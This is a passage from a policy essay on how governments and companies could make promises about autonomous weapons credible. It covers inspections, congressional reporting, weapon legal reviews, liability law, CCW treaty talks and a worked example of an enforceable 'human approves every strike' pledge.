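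The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing it. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February edition.

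METR saw much more confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than the Pentagon tells them about its weapon reviews, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

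Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. These are fair objections to calling METR a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, since a reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have published the February verdict. It is a legal question who could give inspectors authority that a company cannot revoke.

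### Inspection between rivals

Rival states have even more to hide from each other than a company has from its reviewers. Arms-control inspectors have long dealt with this by measuring something simple that reveals little else. Under the New START nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. But even a good method works only if both governments want to use it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

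Some treaties work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states have regularly respected bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without any compliance measures. These weapons give armies few advantages over others. For land mines and cluster munitions, governments report on their stocks and consult each other, while a monitoring project run by campaign groups does much of the checking. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear materials have permanent organisations that send inspectors to declared sites.

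A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, since inspectors could see that a vehicle has no room for people. But armies already depend on such vehicles. A ban on autonomous attacks alone would let armies keep their remotely operated drones, but inspectors could not tell from the outside whether a drone was autonomous or remotely operated. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a rule that inspectors can check and one that armies will accept.

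Inspectors could still learn a good deal without seeing a drone's recognition software or target list. They could count registered drones, look for radio receivers, check the glass boxes and request a signature from each attestation chip. They need not examine every drone. If an army has illegally modified 5% of a large fleet, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one modified drone, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.05 = 60). The inspection would miss drones in an undeclared warehouse and any setting that a soldier changes after the inspectors leave.

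For undeclared weapons, states would have to rely on their own satellites and spies. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that national intelligence should reveal any forbidden programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat, partly because effective autonomous weapons need extensive trials, which are hard to hide. That reasoning was more convincing in 2013 than it is now, because an army can now do much of the work in simulation and can test recognition and tracking openly on a drone that officially waits for an operator.

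The physicists thought their basic scheme was sufficient only for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets. An army would gain most from cheating with swarms that could destroy major weapon systems. For these, the physicists saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare an autonomous mode, and they expected to need stronger measures.

Some of the newest ideas come from efforts to verify limits on AI development rather than on weapons. Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company should give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors have in some countries. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI down. China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside a weapons laboratory, though they might accept them in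 a civilian data centre.

Cryptographic proofs look more promising between rivals because they can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. In principle, an army could use similar proofs to show that the gate program with a certain hash never lets the weapon fire without a signature, while keeping the program secret. An attestation chip would then confirm that a drone was running the program with that hash. Nobody has demonstrated this combination on a weapon, and it would not show who holds the signing key.

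Each side would also suspect the other's chips. Researchers on nuclear inspections propose a practical solution: bring many identical devices and let the other side choose among them. If one state supplies 100 chips, its rival can pick 50 at random to take apart and let the army install the rest. A state that had tampered with ten of them would have less than one chance in 1,000 of getting all ten past the inspection.

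## Which laws and institutions could make a broken promise costly?

An inspection can show that a weapon exceeded a limit, but its owner loses nothing unless someone has the authority to impose a penalty. In the United States, Congress, the Pentagon's own watchdogs and the courts share this authority. Between countries, that authority would have to come from a treaty.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

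Congress has so far dealt with autonomous weapons mainly by requiring the Pentagon to report on them. The defence policy act for 2024 requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Section 1066 of the 2025 act added yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

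Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's senior review for a weapon because of an urgent military need. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The section also extended the yearly reports to cover legal reviews.

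The notice requirement is sensibly designed. The notice follows the decision, so it never delays a weapon, and the duty also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by replacing the current one. But only a waiver triggers the notice, and a weapon that officials classify as exempt from senior review needs no waiver. If the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June widens the exemptions, the Pentagon will have fewer waivers to report.

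Neither section sets a penalty for a late or misleading report, so Congress has to impose its own, usually by withholding money. In the 2026 act, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats. Withholding money can help Congress get documents that members already know about, but it is little use against a waiver that nobody has mentioned. A majority also may not want to embarrass a president of its own party.

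### The proposals for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, when it approved its draft of the defence act for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a text that would put the directive's review process into law. Autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, who must be able to intervene or end an attack
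- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough data for operators to monitor the weapon
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The committee would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

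The record-keeping requirement would probably add the most credibility to promises, because an inspector could check compliance. The central rule is much vaguer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would essentially ban lethal force by autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress would make the Pentagon's phrase binding without defining it. The proposal also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it plainly isn't meant as a prohibition.

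The committee based its text largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's official summary, the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), describes a rule that sounds stricter, requiring that operators be able to switch off "any deployed AI-enabled system" by hand. The directive allows a drone to keep hunting after it loses its radio link, but this rule, read literally, would not. Pentagon lawyers would presumably argue for a looser reading.

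A separate bill in the House of Representatives, introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would exempt missile defences. The word "or" greatly weakens the requirement, since an operator who only supervises would satisfy it. Commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not use AI for five years after the bill took effect. This rule is precise, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated target database that listed the building as military was such a source. The bill would also need to limit how old the evidence could be.

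None of these proposals was law at last report. MeriTalk reports that the Senate committee approved its draft 18 to 9 and the House committee approved a different one 44 to 12. Both chambers must pass a bill, agree on a single text, pass that and send it to the president. The House committee's version is weaker. Liang reports that it tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves most of the detail to the department. On 22 October, three weeks after the 2027 budget year had begun, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put limits in the act.

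### Lawyers who review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a government that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its armed forces have reviewed weapons under their own policy since 1974.

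A review starts when a government studies, develops or acquires a weapon. Lawyers look at what the weapon does, how the armed forces plan to use it and how it performed in tests. They may reject it or allow it under conditions, such as use only at sea. A government that skips the review violates the Protocol, but no inspector would find out and no court would automatically hear the case.

Governments rarely publish these reviews, so nobody can say how often lawyers have stopped a weapon. But publication is possible. A 1990 review of open-tipped sniper ammunition by W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, became public along with its reasoning, and critics have been able to argue with it ever since.

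Legal review also covers less than the public may think. A drone that picks out warships by itself could be lawful and still break a minister's promise that a person approves each attack. The review would protect that promise only if the minister had written it into the conditions of use.

A lawyer may also approve one version of a weapon's software and the army may deploy another. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft on autonomous weapons, would call for a new review whenever a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. Governments could adopt that rule without waiting for a treaty.

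### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because the people who buy weapons have reasons to approve them. The law normally prevents a major programme from moving from limited to full production until the office has reported to Congress on whether the weapon works in realistic conditions.

Poor test results have ended weapons programmes. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a computer-aimed anti-aircraft gun, after operational tests showed that it was little better than what the Army already had. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion on it. The manufacturer lost the rest of the order, which was a much heavier penalty than bad publicity.

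The office's authority covers major programmes and others that its director selects, so an army can buy many cheap drones without the same scrutiny. Using that authority also takes staff, and the office's staffing has only partly recovered since Hegseth ordered a cut to 30 civilians in May 2025. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee wants the office to establish that autonomous weapons function as expected against enemies who adapt. If Congress approves both this duty and the funding cut, the law will require tests that the office has few people to run.

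A different group is responsible for AI models that are not weapons. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to form a team to write a common framework for assessing models by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" systems have at least 500 users a year, and that the definition excludes systems still in research. A powerful model that suggests targets to a staff of 40 might therefore be exempt from the required assessment.

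### Inspectors general, accident inquiries and people who report breaches

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, question staff and report to Congress. The office can open an inquiry without waiting for an accident, and a complaint from a soldier or a member of Congress may be enough. The Defense Secretary can halt an inquiry that touches on war plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress.

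The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate even the defense secretary. In December 2025 the office found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from a personal phone. But the office can only recommend penalties, and Hegseth stayed in his job. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to political removal. President Trump dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

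Accident inquiries, such as those into the *Vincennes* and the Tornado, have produced the best evidence about human control. But the armed force usually decides when to publish, as the long delay over Minab shows. A legislature could set a deadline for publication and require a short public version by then, even if most of the evidence remains secret.

The US Air Force conducts two separate investigations after a serious crash. A safety board takes testimony in confidence, so that a pilot can admit a mistake without supplying evidence for a punishment. A second board normally publishes its report. If strikes by autonomous weapons were investigated this way, the first board could find out why an operator trusted a wrong recommendation, and the second could tell the public whether the operator had really approved the strike.

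Most breaches will cause no accident, so the only witnesses may be the people running the system. US law protects a defence contractor's employees if they report a violation of law connected with a Pentagon contract, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers, among others. An employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the employee with back pay. The law does not protect an employee who gives classified evidence to a newspaper.

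These rules are a poor fit for a company's public pledge. Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees officers using its model in a way that the contract allows but that crosses the company's published red line. The engineer may have no breach of law to report. The company could solve much of this by writing the red line into the contract in the same words it uses in public, and naming a cleared official its staff may report to.

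### When a false assurance breaks the law

A supplier that lies to the Pentagon about a weapon's limits can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. The law applies when someone knowingly asks the government for money on the basis of a false statement that matters to its decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes ignoring an obvious risk that the statement is false.

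A company might sell drones to the Army for $50 million and certify that they always break off an attack when the radio link fails, even though its own tests have shown that some do not. If the fault makes the drones worthless to the Army, the company could owe $150 million before fines. Employees have a strong reason to come forward, because one who brings the case on the government's behalf normally receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government takes over the case, which here would be $22.5 million to $37.5 million.

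The law has worked against false safety claims. In 2012 the American arms manufacturer ATK paid about $37 million to settle claims that it had knowingly supplied the military with flares that might ignite if dropped from ten feet, although the contract required them to withstand such a drop. An ATK employee had started the case.

But the False Claims Act protects the buyer, in this case the Pentagon. If a company tells the public that a person approves every strike, but truthfully tells the Pentagon that the drone has an automatic mode, it has not deceived the Pentagon. A case under the Act is also weaker if officials knew about a fault and kept paying, which the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) is very strong evidence that the false statement did not matter. The Justice Department can also usually have an employee's case dismissed, or it can invoke state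 secrets to keep out the evidence.

The main federal rule on statements to the public is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has often applied the ban to broken privacy promises. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. No well-known case applies the ban to a weapons pledge, and the agency would have to show that the pledge mattered to people who bought, say, a chatbot subscription.

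The closest precedent is a lawsuit against Nike. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued the company over its public statements that it treated factory workers well, and in 2002 the state's supreme court allowed the case to proceed. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. The statements concerned how Nike's goods were made rather than the goods themselves, much as a weapons pledge concerns a company's dealings with its other customers.

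If a company knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something important to the value of its shares, the investors can sue or the Securities and Exchange Commission can act. In 2024 the commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Courts are much more lenient when a company fails to live up to general ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its ethics code, because such codes are aspirational.

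All these rules punish lies more readily than broken promises. A company that sincerely promised in 2018 to avoid weapons and openly changed its mind in 2025 did not lie, whereas one that says "no customer uses our model to select targets" while knowing of such a customer probably is lying. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to make vague promises. A buyer or a stock exchange could counter this by requiring companies to sign a statement every year that answers a few exact questions.

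### Why victims can seldom sue the manufacturer

People injured by a faulty car can sue the company that designed it, but makers of military equipment have a special defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned inside the helicopter. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

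The court held by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable under state law for such a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The majority reasoned that the government should decide how to balance safety against fighting power in a weapon's design. It also reasoned that if suppliers were liable, they would pass the cost of lawsuits on to taxpayers through higher prices.

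For an autonomous weapon, the defence depends on whether the machine behaved as the Pentagon specified. If officials specified an automatic mode and the drone used it as designed, the manufacturer is probably protected from liability. If the specifications required an operator's order and the drone attacked without one, the second condition is not met. The requirement to warn gives the supplier a good reason to tell the Pentagon about known faults, but no reason to tell the public.

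Foreign civilians face a further obstacle. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that neither owed a duty of care to people whom US forces attacked in combat, even by mistake. Iran also brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. Families without a government willing to bring such a case would have had no comparable route.

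### What the draft treaty text would require

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the rules on self-destructing mines. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The December 2025 draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It expressly includes weapons for which an operator has set the target types in advance. This closes the gap in the old British definition, which excluded almost any machine that followed its programming.

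Under the draft, governments may not use such weapons if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the laws of war require. They should also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the GGE on LAWS listed practical measures for this. Armies should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Governments must also have an effective way to investigate possible violations.

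An inspector could check several of these measures, particularly a numerical limit on attacks. But the draft provides for no inspectors and leaves investigations to the government whose forces fired the weapon. Many of its provisions also use "should" rather than "must".

By July 2026 the draft had gained a requirement that weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC called the text strong enough to start negotiations but wanted two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians in the afternoon, so a weapon relying on the morning's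 description could hit civilians.

The experts' group adopted its report on 4 September. Le Poidevin of Reuters, citing two diplomats, reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Austria's delegate later told a preparatory meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no need for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Turkey supported the wording on judgment and control only on the understanding that it created no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

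The review conference in November did not start negotiations, although most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts how the wording was weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.

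Løvold, who wanted a treaty, says the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. The consensus rule does give them a veto, as it does every other member. The more hopeful reading is that talks continue with the major military powers present. Either way, governments currently have no specific duties to one another about autonomous weapons beyond the existing laws of war.

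Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not bind states that stayed out, but it could influence their suppliers and allies. The mine ban has a withdrawal rule that would suit promises about autonomous weapons. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all at peace, gave notice in 2025 and left. Ukraine could not leave because it was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. A legal obligation can make withdrawal slower and more conspicuous, but it may not restrain an army that believes its survival is at stake.

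### Rivals, secrecy and speed

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments favour responsible use but fear that their rivals won't follow the same rules, according to BTW Media. The fear is reasonable. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* argues that the United States and China are abandoning efforts at restraint.

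The dilemma applies mainly to limits that put an army at a disadvantage in battle. If one side's drones abort when jammed and the other side's continue, the first side may lose. A government should not promise that limit permanently without a way to withdraw if a rival gains an advantage. But an army can keep records of its own strikes, test its weapons and publish how many waivers it has granted without its rival's consent. Those duties help it find faults and avoid shooting its own aircraft, whatever China or Russia does.

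Disclosure can help an enemy even when it contains no technical detail. If the Pentagon reported no approved autonomous weapons for three years, a rival would learn that it need not prepare for them. To reduce this risk, a government could publish totals a year late and give current figures to the committees and to an inspector with a security clearance. The waiver notice already works roughly this way, with an unclassified part and a secret annex. The annex may have to include how a weapon behaves when its communications link fails.

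In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Basumallik and colleagues. This may be right in a war, because troops under drone attack can't wait 150 days while testers fly 3,000 missions, and a defence that works nine times out of ten is much better than none.

Some rules cause less delay than others, though. Officials can report a waiver after granting it, and keep records during the fighting, without delaying the weapon's users. Prior approval and long tests do cause delays, so a sensible law would let officials skip them in an emergency for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and require the missing tests before any extension. Skipping tests can also waste time. If the Army had skipped the Sergeant York's trials, it would have had the gun sooner but would then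 have had to replace it because it was useless.

### Scoring the mechanisms

The scores below are rough judgments of how much each mechanism would help a promise meet the five conditions. The control column shows whether the mechanism applies to the people who decide how the weapon behaves.

| Mechanism | Precise | Observable | Control | Costly to break | Hard to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
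| Reports and waiver notices to Congress | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Senate committee's 2027 text, if enacted | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Legal reviews of weapons | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Pentagon test office | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong for major programmes | Partial |
| Inspectors general and accident inquiries | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial |
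| False Claims Act | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Laws against deceiving the public or investors | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Treaty based on the December 2025 draft | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial |

The False Claims Act and the test office can impose the heaviest consequences, but the Act mainly protects the Pentagon as a buyer, and the test office depends on the Pentagon for its staff. Only a new act can end the reports to Congress, but a breach has no automatic consequence. A legislature could combine the durability of the reports with a heavier consequence by writing a duty into law and attaching a fixed penalty for breaching it.

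### Rewriting "a human will approve every strike"

Suppose a defence minister who wants to buy 200 attack drones tells the legislature that "a human will approve every strike". This promise does not specify what approval involves or what the drones will do when jammed. A version that people could rely on might read as follows.

- **Definition:** A strike is any release of a weapon, or a drone's final dive at a target. A human approves it by viewing an image of that individual target no more than two minutes old and then ordering the attack. The power to stop an attack does not count as approval. A drone that loses its link before the order must break off. The promise does not cover guns and missiles that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles and drones.
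- **Records:** The console seals a record of what the operator saw, the order and the time. The army also counts the munitions it has used, so that missing records show up.
- **Inspector:** The legislature appoints an inspector with a security clearance, a separate budget and a single seven-year term. The inspector chooses which strikes to check and publishes the number of breaches every six months.
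- **Penalty:** After an unapproved strike, the unit stops using the drones until the inspector accepts a remedy. If the army hid the breach, the funding law automatically freezes $200 million of its drone purchases. A strike without a record counts as a breach unless the army can show an innocent cause. A manufacturer whose software caused the breach repays the price of the affected drones.
- **Notice:** The minister gives 180 days' public notice before changing or ending the promise. In an emergency the minister may suspend it for 30 days, but must announce this within 24 hours, and only the legislature can extend the suspension.

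Whether a penalty deters a breach depends on its size and the chance that the breach is detected and proved. Suppose an army carries out 1,200 strikes in a year and an inspector checks 300 at random. A single unapproved strike has a 25% chance of being checked. If the records prove the breach in 80% of those cases, the chance of detection and proof is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, so a $200 million penalty makes the expected loss from hiding the strike $40 million. The army should keep its promise if the breach is worth less to it than that. If 12 strikes were unapproved, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one.

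A war might raise the value of one unapproved strike to $60 million. The chance of detecting and proving it would then have to exceed 30%, so the inspector would need to check more than 450 of the 1,200 strikes. The law should therefore give the inspector enough staff to check more strikes when fighting starts, which is also when the army will least want inspections.

Under this promise, the army will make fewer successful attacks, because jammed drones will turn back. If the minister finds that loss unacceptable, a narrower promise could require a person to approve every strike while the link works, and allow the drones to attack only armoured vehicles, within a marked area, for ten minutes after it fails. This would reassure fewer voters, but an inspector could check it in the same way.
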